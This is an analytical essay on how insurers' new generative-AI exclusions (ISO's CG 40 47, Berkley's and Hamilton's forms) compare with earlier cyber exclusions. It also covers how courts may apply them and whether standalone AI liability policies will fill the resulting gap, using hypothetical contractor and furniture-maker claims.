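The CrowdStrike outage is an even better counterexample, because it involved no attacker. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. One supplier's mistake disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day, which is what Kalinich fears from an AI provider. CSIS seems to accept this elsewhere in the same paper, where it says the outage showed in conventional software the pattern that CSIS expects from a flawed AI model.

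CSIS's claim is more defensible if it is limited to liability insurance. The difference between cyber and AI may matter less to property insurers, who have already had to deal with linked losses. The hackers who broke into Sony's PlayStation network did not gain access to the records of every other company with similar software, and the lawsuits that followed were about Sony. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage hit many companies at once, but mainly caused losses to the companies themselves rather than claims by outsiders. A flawed AI model could lead outsiders to bring claims against many companies at once, and general liability insurance covers claims by outsiders.

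### What is distinctive about a shared AI model

When a computer crashes, its owner knows to stop relying on it, but an AI model's overestimate of a joint's strength looks like any other answer. A furniture maker could use a design based on that answer for a year before the first chair collapsed, and by then other firms could have sold thousands of chairs with the same fault. Gallagher Re warns that AI failures "can propagate instantly across industries and borders", according to The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*. That describes an outage well, but a design fault that goes unnoticed for months could cost liability insurers more than one that shows up immediately.

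Insurers would also struggle to estimate their exposure in advance. Laux and colleagues explain that an external scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but can't easily show what the company uses it for. An insurer might know that 3,000 of its customers use the same model, but not whether 2,900 of them use it to write emails or to design furniture. Questionnaires help, but the answers go out of date as companies find new uses.

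If a shared model did cause losses, insurers might recover little from its developer. After paying a claim, an insurer can often take over its policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss. But AI companies' standard contracts limit what a customer can recover, and CSIS says OpenAI's limit is the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the furniture maker pays $240 a year for its design tool, its insurer might recover no more than $240 of a $300,000 claim. Several developers promise to protect customers against intellectual property claims, so an insurer might recover more on a claim over a copied slogan. The furniture maker's injured customer never agreed to the contract and could sue the developer directly, which might reduce what the insurer has to pay.

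However, firms that share a model ask it different questions, run different versions and have different people check the answers. A false figure for the strength of a joint affects only firms that ask about that kind of joint, and a competent joiner might notice it. Ten thousand customers of one AI company are therefore less closely linked than 10,000 computers that install the same faulty update. Their losses would probably be closer to the last row of the first table than to the middle row, though even losses like those in the last row are enough to trouble an insurer.

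The danger of linked losses gives insurers good reason to limit what they would pay for one shared failure. Gallagher Re recommends that reinsurers set such limits, and Chubb already excludes some shared failures. CG 40 47 goes much further because it also removes coverage for claims unrelated to any others. An insurer worried only about linked losses could keep paying when a furniture maker's AI tool copies a slogan, and refuse or cap claims when a fault in a shared model injures people across the country. It would then have to prove, for each claim, that the shared model caused the harm.

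## Whether AI can be separated from other causes of loss

An insurer that relies on an AI exclusion has to show what part AI played in the loss, which is often harder than it was for cyber. Cyber exclusions mostly depend on an event, such as hackers copying card numbers, and investigators can usually find out whether it happened. Generative AI, however, is a tool that a firm may use many times on one job without trouble, and an accident on that job may have nothing to do with the AI.

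### The wording of the exclusions

The table compares three AI exclusions with two earlier ISO exclusions for data. The 2004 wording comes from United Policyholders' *Guidance for Businesses on Buying Cyber Liability Insurance*, and the 2014 wording from HeplerBroom's *Do ISO's New “Access or Disclosure of Confidential or Personal Information”* (2014). For the AI exclusions, PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) prints CG 40 47, National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints Berkley's form, and Policyholder Pulse quotes Hamilton Insurance Group's exclusion.

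| Exclusion | Key words | What the insurer must connect to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ISO's data exclusion (2004) | Damages "arising out of the loss of" electronic data, damage to it or inability to access it | Something that happened to data |
| ISO's data-breach exclusion, CG 21 06 (2014) | Injury "arising out of any access to or disclosure of" confidential or personal information | A disclosure |
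| ISO's AI exclusion, CG 40 47 (2026) | Injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI | A type of software |
| Hamilton's AI exclusion | Anything "arising out of, or in any way involving" generative AI use | Any use of that software |
| Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion | Claims "arising out of, or attributable to" the "actual or alleged use" of AI, or its development or deployment | Any use of AI by anyone, or an allegation of it |

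All five contain the phrase "arising out of", so the cyber exclusions were no stricter about causation. The difference lies in what follows the phrase. A disclosure of medical records means that something has gone wrong, whereas using a chatbot is an ordinary part of the working day. CG 40 47 doesn't even mention use, and connects the injury directly to the software. (Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* and Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* both describe the form as also excluding losses "attributable to" generative AI, but those words appear in Berkley's form, not ISO's.)

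In *AI Exclusions*, Harrington tests Berkley's wording by replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "computers". The result would exclude any use of a computer by anyone, which he thinks would make the policy useless. Insurers never wrote cyber exclusions that broad. Even ISO's 2023 exclusion, its broadest cyber form for general liability, requires a "cyber incident" such as a virus or unauthorised access.

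CG 40 47 also preserves less cover for bodily injury than CG 21 06 did. CG 21 06 has an exception for bodily injury resulting from corrupted data, so it preserves cover if a server fault corrupts a building contractor's safety instructions and someone is hurt because a step is missing. CG 40 47 has no such exception for an injury caused by a chatbot leaving out the same step.

### What counts as AI

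ISO's definition of generative AI depends on whether a trained system has "the ability to create content or responses", regardless of what the user asks it to do. So a site manager who writes the safety instructions himself and asks a chatbot only to correct the spelling has still used generative AI.

The word "responses" could widen the definition further, because a camera that has learned to recognise people responds to something when it sounds an alarm as someone walks too close to a digger. But an insurer would probably struggle to exclude a claim on that basis, because the defined term is "generative" AI and courts usually resolve doubts about an exclusion in the policyholder's favour.

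Berkley's definition includes predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it would almost certainly include the camera. But it applies only to a system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, and few users can tell whether theirs does. An older alarm that sounds whenever anything comes within two metres follows a fixed rule, so it probably isn't AI under the definition, although the two alarms could look much the same on site. In the National Law Review, lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth point out that brokers, risk managers, claims handlers and judges are not AI engineers, and expect them to disagree about what the definition includes.

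Hamilton's definition includes systems that produce text, images, audio or synthetic data in response to a user's prompts, and gives ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. The list is already dated, since Google has renamed Bard as Gemini, but the definition isn't limited to those tools. The reference to prompts may matter more, because software that rewrites a building schedule every night without being prompted might fall outside Hamilton's definition but inside ISO's.

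Customers can't always make such comparisons before they buy, because the forms that insurers submit to each state are not always public. Leung and colleagues list Cincinnati Financial, AIG and Great American among the insurers that have filed their own AI exclusions, but they had to rely on trade press summaries for several of these filings.

### How courts read "arising out of"

In *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, Crawford (2026) explains that US courts generally read "arising out of" to require only a causal connection, which need not be direct. He gives the example of an email program that suggests a reply containing a crucial typo. People would normally blame the sender for not proofreading it, but a broad AI exclusion could remove cover for the resulting loss.

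A long chain of events can connect the use of AI to a loss. In a ServiceTitan survey of more than 1,000 construction industry leaders, which Rosanes cites, 38% of contractors said AI had a measurable effect on their business, up from 17% in 2025. They used it most for estimating costs and managing bids. Suppose an AI estimate allows too few hours for a job, the contractor sends too few people, and a tired worker drops a beam on a passer-by. An insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the estimate.

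Policyholder Pulse says courts have rejected attempts to apply such phrases to any claim with a remote connection to the excluded conduct, and have found coverage where the injury could have happened without that conduct. Crawford and the lawyers at Policyholder Pulse all represent policyholders, and their views don't really conflict. Courts can apply an exclusion when the excluded conduct is an indirect cause and still refuse when it is a trivial one. Nobody yet knows how they will distinguish the two for AI.

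Policyholders also benefit from the rule that helped Merck, under which courts read exclusions narrowly and interpret unclear wording against the insurer. Mondaq's *Judge Applies Well Established Rules of Policy Interpretation* describes a Massachusetts federal court ruling of 10 February 2026 that applied this rule. A real estate agency had used an architect's drawings to advertise a house and faced a copyright suit. Its insurer relied on an exclusion for disputes over the theft, misappropriation or "improper use" of funds, account information or other property. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV held that no reasonable policyholder would think this exclusion applied to copyright, and that it was at least ambiguous. The insurer had to defend the agency and pay its legal fees in the coverage dispute.

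That ruling did not involve AI, and it may not help a policyholder much against CG 40 47. The insurer lost because it gave too broad a meaning to a vague phrase in a list about money and property. CG 40 47 is one short sentence with a defined term, and a chatbot is plainly generative AI, so the policyholder would have a better argument about causation.

A difference in wording between ISO's AI exclusions and the assault exclusion it filed with them may help policyholders. HeplerBroom notes that some courts have refused to apply sexual abuse exclusions when the victim sued the abuser's employer for negligent hiring or supervision, because the claim was about the employer's own negligence. ISO's new assault exclusion addresses that argument by expressly excluding negligence in hiring, training and supervision. The AI exclusion CG 40 47 has no such wording, so a contractor could argue that an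 injury arose out of a manager's careless checking of an AI draft rather than the draft itself.

Courts that require only a causal connection may reject this argument, since an accident can arise out of two mistakes at once. The contractor would have even less chance against Berkley's wording, which specifically excludes deficient AI procedures and training. It also excludes a firm's failure to notice that someone else used AI to create material the firm received.

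### Why an allegation can decide who pays for the defence

An insurer's duty to defend begins when someone files a suit, before anything is proved. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* explains that the duty applies if there is any possibility of coverage. Courts therefore start by comparing the complaint with the policy.

Judge Rennie's ruling against Meta shows that insurers can avoid paying defence costs based on the allegations alone. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) reports that he considered only what the complaints alleged, without deciding whether it was true. The ruling applied only to defence costs. Whether the insurers owed any damages was a separate question that might need evidence.

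A claim against a small contractor may end before anyone presents evidence. If the insurer refuses to defend the contractor, the contractor has to pay for lawyers or settle quickly, and a settlement usually means there is no finding on whether the chatbot caused the accident. The wording of the complaint can therefore determine whether the insurance helps the contractor.

Fenwick calls this "classification risk", because the same AI system can lead to claims under different policies depending on how the injured party describes the claim. An insured contractor can pay more than an uninsured one, so the injured party's lawyer may write about bad safety instructions and leave out the chatbot, at least until the insurer has agreed to defend. States differ on whether an insurer may refuse to defend because of facts the complaint doesn't mention.

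Carefully labeling a claim may not keep it outside an AI exclusion if the complaint mentions the chatbot. Malone and O'Neill note that Rennie looked past the word "negligence" to the conduct the plaintiffs described. A judge who did the same with an AI exclusion could ignore the label "negligent supervision" if every fact in the complaint was about a chatbot's mistake.

Allegations matter even more under Berkley's exclusion, which uses the words "actual or alleged". ISO used "alleged" in its new exclusions for assault and human trafficking, but not in the AI exclusions it filed with them. The difference in wording may have little effect on defence costs, which depend on allegations anyway, but it could have a large effect on damages. If a plaintiff blames AI and a trial shows that AI had no part in the injury, ISO's CG 40 47 shouldn't apply. Under Berkley's wording, an insurer could argue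 that the false allegation is enough to exclude the claim.

### A contractor's claim

Suppose a contractor asks a chatbot to draft safety instructions for opening up a wall with electric cables behind it. A site manager edits the draft and hands it out. The final version doesn't tell workers to switch off the power, and a subcontractor's employee suffers a serious shock and sues the contractor. (The worker has to be someone else's employee for this example, because general liability policies normally exclude injuries to a firm's own staff and leave those to workers' compensation.)

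Most of the exclusions wouldn't affect this claim. CG 40 48 applies only to Coverage B, which doesn't cover electric shocks. CG 35 08 attaches to separate coverage for products and finished work, and this job was still under way. That exclusion might matter if the contractor had given the same instructions to the building's owner and a maintenance worker had followed them a year later. The data-breach exclusion doesn't apply because nobody disclosed any personal information.

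Berkley's best-known form attaches to D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies, where a contractor wouldn't normally look for bodily injury cover. But Leung and colleagues list a separate Berkley filing for general liability and other policies, which raises the question of what the "absolute" wording would exclude there.

Whether AI can be separated from other causes of loss depends on what the chatbot did. Leung and colleagues suggest that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or part of the background. They think this makes silent AI a harder problem than silent cyber, where the question is usually whether a loss involved a cyber event. The table applies their four categories to the electric shock. Its judgments are estimates because no court has interpreted either wording.

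| Role of AI | What happened | CG 40 47 | Berkley's wording in a general liability policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The chatbot left out the step, and the manager didn't notice | Probably excluded | Excluded |
| Tool | The manager forgot the step in his own notes, and the chatbot only tidied his prose | Doubtful, because his notes would have been just as dangerous without it | Probably excluded |
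| Product | The contractor supplied a safety chatbot to its subcontractors, and it told the worker that the power was off | Almost certainly excluded | Excluded |
| Background | The chatbot included the step, and the manager deleted it | Probably covered | Possibly excluded, if the worker's suit blames the chatbot |

The manager's review may not preserve coverage in the first row. Gallagher warns that if an AI-assisted drawing contributes to a structural failure, the insurer may invoke the exclusion even if staff reviewed and approved the drawing. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* gives similar examples of a wrong structural calculation and an invented building specification. These are arguments an insurer may make, and a judge might reject them, particularly if the manager rewrote most of the text.

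Other facts could change the answer even if the chatbot made the mistake:

- **The worker never read the instructions.** The missing step then had no effect on what he did, and the injury probably didn't arise out of AI.
- **The worker also blames something else.** If the suit says the contractor failed to label the cables, the insurer may have to defend all of it, because that allegation could succeed without the chatbot.
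- **A different firm used the chatbot.** Haynes Boone quotes an exclusion for the use of generative AI "by the insured", which might not apply if an outside safety consultant wrote the instructions. ISO's wording has no such limit, and Berkley's includes AI use by "any person or entity".

Separating AI from other causes of a loss requires someone to reconstruct how a page of instructions was written. After a data breach, a company usually hires specialists to find out how the hackers got in. But a contractor may have no record of which sentences came from a chatbot, and the manager who edited them may not remember what he changed. Because the insurer has to prove that its exclusion applies, missing records could help the contractor keep its coverage. Gallagher's advice that firms document how people review AI output is good for safety, but the same documents would help an insurer prove that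 the firm used AI.

### A count of 55 threats and 26 products

The ISO exclusions appear to remove much more coverage when read broadly than when read narrowly. Leung and colleagues paired 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gave them 1,430 combinations to rate. The threats came mainly from catalogues that security specialists maintain, and include false answers, deepfake fraud and hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent.

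Three people rated each combination separately, using the same evidence and rules. They used AI models to find sources and check for consistency, but not to decide the ratings. When the raters disagreed, they discussed the evidence, and if they still disagreed, they chose the more cautious rating. They found 243 combinations with express cover, 127 with silent cover and 91 with an exclusion. The other 969 were irrelevant or had too little public evidence.

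The researchers treated ISO's three AI forms as one item and rated it as excluding only three of the 55 threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's absolute exclusion and 33 for the exclusions that some insurers use for architects and engineers. For ISO, they counted only threats that the published wording directly captures, and they acknowledge that a broad reading of "arising out of" would make the count much higher. The gap between three and 39 therefore partly reflects their caution and isn't a reliable measure of how much narrower ISO's forms are.

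The study may also err in the other direction, by overstating express cover. If an insurer's product page mentioned "hallucination", the researchers counted that as express cover without seeing the contract. Express cover accounts for 52.7% of the combinations where they found any position, but they describe this as an upper bound. Several threats also overlap, so a product can gain two or three points for covering nearly the same loss.

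The study's four roles for AI (cause, tool, product and background) are more useful here than its totals. The contractor's insurer has to tell these roles apart using a one-sentence exclusion that doesn't distinguish between them.

### Whether the wording will improve

Insurers can reply that cyber was also hard to define, and that the wording improved. HeplerBroom points out that ISO's 2013 endorsement, which deleted the privacy offence from Coverage B, also removed cover for traditional privacy claims that had nothing to do with hacking. The narrower exclusions of 2014 removed less cover unintentionally and were easier for insurers to defend in court.

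AI exclusions could develop in the same way. ISO could limit its form to injuries that AI output directly causes, or restore cover where a qualified person checked the output. Either change would create new disputes, for example over who is qualified, but the contractor would at least know which uses of a chatbot put its cover at risk. Gallagher already suggests that contractors ask for custom exceptions.

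The comparison only partly supports insurers. ISO tailors its wording as an issue develops, according to Insurance Journal's *ISO Comments on CGL Endorsements for Data Breach Liability Exclusions* (2014), but it has had few AI claims to help it narrow its new form. Cyber exclusions also didn't always become narrower over time. ISO's 2023 form removed bodily injury cover that earlier forms had often left in place. And better drafting can't entirely solve a problem that comes from the technology. Insurers could describe data breaches more precisely as they learned more about them, but AI is becoming part of software that people use for almost everything.

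Courts will have to interpret the current wording first. Insurance Journal identified no leading case in July 2026, and no ruling on an AI exclusion seems to have been published by early December. In a December article, Lyons still treats the disputes as yet to come.

ISO's AI exclusions became available only in January 2026. Before a coverage dispute can begin, an insurer has to attach one to a policy at renewal, someone has to get hurt and sue, and the insurer has to refuse the claim. Sony waited almost three years after the PlayStation attack for a trial judge's ruling on its insurance. At that pace, a contractor whose subcontractor's employee suffered a shock in spring 2026 would get a first ruling in early 2029. By then the contractor would have renewed its policy two or three more times, on wording that perhaps no court had interpreted.

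## Whether separate AI insurance will fill the gap

A business that loses AI cover under its ordinary policies may be able to buy it separately. According to CSIS, Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, says insurers are following the "same playbook" they used for cyber. The table shows how far each market has developed.

| Step | Cyber | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First large claims | 2011 (Sony's data breach) and 2017 (NotPetya) | 2025 (Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover) |
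| First ISO exclusions | 2001 for general liability, 2020 for property | January 2026 for general liability |
| First separate policies | 1999, at Lloyd's | 2018 (Munich Re's performance cover) and April 2025 (Armilla's liability policy) |
| Duty to declare cover | Lloyd's, in phases from January 2020 to July 2021 | None by early December 2026 |
| A market of some size | About $4 billion of US premiums in 2020 | No published total |

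As with cyber, some insurers were selling separate AI policies before ISO's first AI exclusion, but such policies take much longer to reach the businesses that lose cover. Cyber insurance took about 21 years after its first policy to reach $4 billion a year in US premiums. At that pace, AI insurance would reach the same amount in 2039, counting from Munich Re's product, or in 2046, counting from Armilla's. CSIS also arrives at 2046, which it considers far too late for a technology that businesses are adopting now.

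### What the policies pay for

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are young companies that design and sell AI policies, while established insurers pay the claims. AXA XL, Coalition and CFC have instead added AI wording to policies they already sold. The table draws mainly on CSIS and on Leung and colleagues' product list.

| Product | What triggers payment | Who can buy it | Limit in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
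| Munich Re's aiSure | A model performs worse than an agreed target | Firms with a model whose performance the insurer can measure | Depends on the guarantee |
| Armilla | Model errors, hallucinations or failures by AI agents | Companies that use or sell AI | $25 million |
| AIUC | An AI agent gives false answers, infringes rights or leaks data | AI companies, after an audit | $50 million |
| Testudo | A lawsuit over generative AI | Medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI | $9.25 million |
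| AXA XL's endorsement | Poisoned training data, misuse of data rights or a breach of the EU's AI Act | Cyber customers with their own generative AI models | Depends on the cyber policy |
| Coalition's endorsements | AI-related security failures, payments induced by deepfakes, and the cost of responding to deepfakes | Cyber customers | Depends on the cyber policy |
| CFC's wording | AI-related claims of the kinds each policy covers | Buyers of several of its policies, including intellectual property | Depends on the policy |

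Limits have risen a little over the past year. Armilla (2026) announced its $25 million limit in January. Armilla says its later package with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer offers "$25 million or more" of AI cover alongside $10 million of cyber cover. Testudo's limit reached $9.25 million when two more insurers agreed to back it, according to one of them, Atrium. AIUC's limit has stayed at $50 million since the company's launch in July 2025, which Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* covered. CSIS gives the same figure more than a year after the launch.

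Testudo's policy is "claims-made", so it covers lawsuits that arrive during the policy year. This removes much of the delay that worries general liability insurers, because the insurer knows soon after the year ends which claims it faces. But the customer has to keep renewing the policy to stay covered. If the furniture maker designs a chair with an AI tool in 2026 and an injured customer sues in 2028, the firm is covered only if it still has a claims-made policy in 2028.

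The package from Armilla and Chaucer is designed to prevent disputes over which policy applies. The cyber policy pays first for breaches and system outages, and the AI policy pays when a model causes a loss without any cyber event. The furniture maker would claim on its cyber policy if a hacker altered its design tool, and on its AI policy if the tool got a calculation wrong on its own.

Most of the new AI cover does not replace what ISO's exclusions remove, because insurers are adding it to other kinds of policy. AXA XL and Coalition put theirs in cyber insurance. In September, CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Beazley added two endorsements the same month, one for companies that voluntarily shut down an AI system and one for regulatory penalties (Recamara, 2026, *Beazley launches cover for AI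 shutdowns, regulatory penalties*). A US programme from Mayflower and Hadron covers E&O, employment and D&O claims (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Mayflower and Hadron launch US dedicated affirmative AI liability program*).

An injured customer's claim over the collapsed chair doesn't fit any of these. One of the standalone liability policies might pay it, but their sellers mostly advertise cover for false answers, infringement and leaked data. The furniture maker's owner would need to check that the policy covers bodily injury, the most serious loss that CG 40 47 excludes.

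### Why a firm's own model is easier to insure

Munich Re's aiSure shows how an insurer can price AI risk without years of claims data. According to Leung and colleagues, the policyholder promises its own customers that a model will meet a certain standard, and Munich Re backs the promise. The premium rises with how much the model is used, and regular reports let Munich Re spot a problem affecting several customers.

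Suppose a company sells a camera system that detects boards too weak for chair legs, and guarantees sawmills that it will catch at least 95% of them. In a test, it catches 970 of 1,000 weak boards. If its true rate is 97%, the number it catches in another 1,000 will vary around 970 with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.97 × 0.03), or about 5. The insurer can therefore calculate, before anyone has made a claim, that chance alone would push the number below 950 less than once in 1,000 batches.

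The larger risk is that conditions change. A sawmill might start cutting a kind of wood that is new to the system, and the system's accuracy might fall to 90%. The insurer can limit this risk by restricting the guarantee to certain woods or by requiring new tests.

There is no such measure for the furniture maker's use of a general chatbot. The furniture maker asks about joints one day and slogans the next, and nobody has agreed on an acceptable error rate. The chatbot's developer can also change the model without asking the furniture maker or its insurer. CSIS explains that when a customer controls its own model, an underwriter can check where the training data came from, how the customer tests the model and who is responsible for it. A customer that rents someone else's model usually can't provide that information.

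AXA XL's endorsement leaves out companies that use outside services such as ChatGPT. CSIS considers these companies the customers most likely to need it.

A firm's own model is also less likely to cause losses at many insured companies at once. A fault in the camera system affects one developer and the sawmills it supplies, whereas Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. An insurer that sold 200 policies with $25 million limits to users of the same model could owe up to $5 billion for one fault. Lower limits reduce that risk but make the policies less useful to customers.

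Insurers sell AI coverage to companies that use other firms' models, as Testudo's policy shows, but they have to rely more on exclusions and on what customers tell them.

### Stated demand and actual purchases

The best evidence that businesses want AI insurance is the Geneva Association survey in the report by Jia and colleagues. The respondents were 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS reports that more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for an explicit generative AI extension.

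An extension is an addition to an existing policy, so the survey answer about price supports AI endorsements at least as much as separate policies. The extra money also might not be enough to cover AI claims. If the furniture maker pays $5,000 a year for general liability insurance, 10% more is $500. An insurer that expected AI to raise its claims by a quarter would need a larger increase, and the survey doesn't show how many buyers would accept one.

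People also find it easier to say in a survey that they need insurance than to pay for it. Trout and colleagues cite another survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that insurance could speed adoption, but it also suggests that many companies manage the risk without paying a premium, by using AI less.

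There is very little evidence of actual purchases. Nobody seems to have published the number of AI policies in force or the premiums they bring in. CSIS names one AIUC customer, the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. Insurers probably would not have backed higher limits at Armilla and Testudo if nobody had been buying, but the increases may reflect a few large customers or confidence about the future. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo said in February 2026 that his company wanted to be "early in the market", according to S&P Global. Investors also seem to want to be early. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges from Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports that the San Francisco company Harbor launched in October with $10 million to address the risks of AI agents.

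Many businesses have little reason to buy separate AI insurance yet, because their ordinary policies do not mention AI and may well cover losses from it. Demand could rise as insurers attach more AI exclusions. Cyber insurance gives limited support for this, since the number of US cyber policies did not grow when property insurers began excluding cyber losses.

AI companies have a stronger reason to buy, because insurance helps them sell. A bank may be more willing to let an outside company's AI agent deal with its customers if an insurer has had the agent audited and will pay when it fails. AIUC was set up to provide both the audit and the insurance, according to *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round* (Gallin, 2025). Trout and colleagues find that demand today is concentrated among technology suppliers, companies backed by private investors, and firms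 in finance, law and medicine. The furniture maker is in none of these groups, and its customers are unlikely to ask whether it has AI insurance.

### What a small firm can buy

Hinton reports that no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the admitted market when Romanosky and Robinson of RAND published their study in September 2026. By then, insurers had been filing AI exclusions in that market for a year.

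The contrast is less serious than it looks, because surplus lines insurers mostly don't have to file their forms. Armilla, for example, sells policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers and lists Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex among its backers. Insurers that don't have to file can change their prices and wording quickly, which suits a new risk, and standalone cyber insurance grew in much the same way.

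The difference between licensed and surplus lines insurers matters for a small firm. Leung and colleagues warn that a surplus lines policy can leave the buyer with less protection if the insurer fails. State guaranty funds generally pay at least part of the claims of a failed licensed insurer, but not those of a surplus lines insurer. An agent who normally sells standard policies may also not offer AI cover unless the customer asks.

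Price may be a smaller obstacle. PYMNTS reports that standalone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The furniture maker could probably afford a premium at the bottom of that range, and even the lowest of those limits is higher than its $1 million general liability limit. The low limits that CSIS criticises are a serious problem for a large bank or an AI developer, but not for a business of this size.

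Some insurers have begun to design AI policies for smaller businesses. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched one in March 2026, according to Leung and colleagues. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the cyber insurer Cowbell announced another in November. Cowbell's policy is for businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, so it may not suit a firm that uses AI only to design chairs and write advertisements.

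The furniture maker would probably do better to add an endorsement to its general liability policy than to buy a second policy. It would deal with one insurer and have less need to prove whether the AI tool or a careless worker caused the chair to collapse. But the insurer would have to be willing to sell back the cover that its exclusion had removed.

### How quickly the market could grow

Trout and colleagues think that AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030. They mean the total a large company could assemble by buying policies from several insurers, each paying after the one below has reached its limit. The industry calls this a tower. OpenAI reportedly had a tower of up to $300 million for AI risks in October 2025, according to CSIS. To reach $1 billion by the end of 2030, that total would have to grow by about 26% a year. Starting from AIUC's $50 million at the end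 of 2026, the limit would have to more than double every year.

Coverage could plausibly grow beyond OpenAI's level, but $1 billion would still not have covered Anthropic's copyright settlement. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged OpenAI's coverage, says insurers don't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. Insurers would first need to become much more comfortable with linked losses.

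AI insurance has some advantages that cyber insurance lacked. Insurers, brokers and lawyers already know how to build a separate market for a digital risk, because many of them worked on cyber. Customers are also adopting AI quickly. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025.

The biggest advantage may be testing. An insurer can give an AI agent thousands of realistic tasks, count the failures and set a price from the results, so it relies less on old claims and on the kind of questionnaire that served cyber insurers badly. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to begin with frequent, labour-intensive tests and later to receive usage data from AI developers and cloud companies. With the furniture maker's permission, its insurer might then learn from the developer whether the firm uses the chatbot for structural calculations.

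But test results go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, an agent at the end of a twelve-month policy could be taking on tasks eight times as long as those in the insurer's original test. They also find that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. Insurers would have to repeat their tests during the year, and someone would have to pay for the extra testing.

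Trout and colleagues also make their forecast conditional on insurers cooperating to share data on incidents, agree on standards and model the losses that one faulty AI system could cause at many companies. An insurer that pays for one of these efforts alone may gain little until the others are in place, and its competitors would share the benefit. Cyber insurers had the same reasons to pool data and, as Schwarcz and Wolff found, mostly didn't do it well.

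The shortage of loss data is the main reason to doubt whether separate AI insurance will fill the gap. Leung and colleagues could not find a published record of how claims had developed for any of the AI insurance products they studied. Armilla and AIUC had been selling policies for less than two years, and Munich Re doesn't publish separate loss figures for aiSure. The low limits could therefore mean that insurers expect heavy losses, or only that they don't yet know what to expect.

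Leung and colleagues also describe a companion study that compared the available cover with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products expressly covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent cause of incidents. Drift rarely makes the news, so most cases will be missing from a public database. Even so, the comparison suggests that insurers are starting with the AI risks they can measure, which may not be the ones that cause customers the most trouble.

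In *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, Snape (2026) reported in October that dedicated AI policies were becoming more common, though much of the risk still spanned existing kinds of insurance. If that continues, Abraham and Sharkey could be right that AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, but most of the growth could come from AI companies and large businesses. A small firm would benefit sooner if ordinary insurers added AI cover to the policies it already buys.

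Leung and colleagues say that early losses might also cause insurers to reduce the AI cover they offer. If its insurer stopped selling AI policies, a furniture maker with a one-year, claims-made policy could not renew it. The company would then have no AI cover for the chairs it had already sold, unless it had bought extra time to report claims or found another insurer willing to cover its past work.
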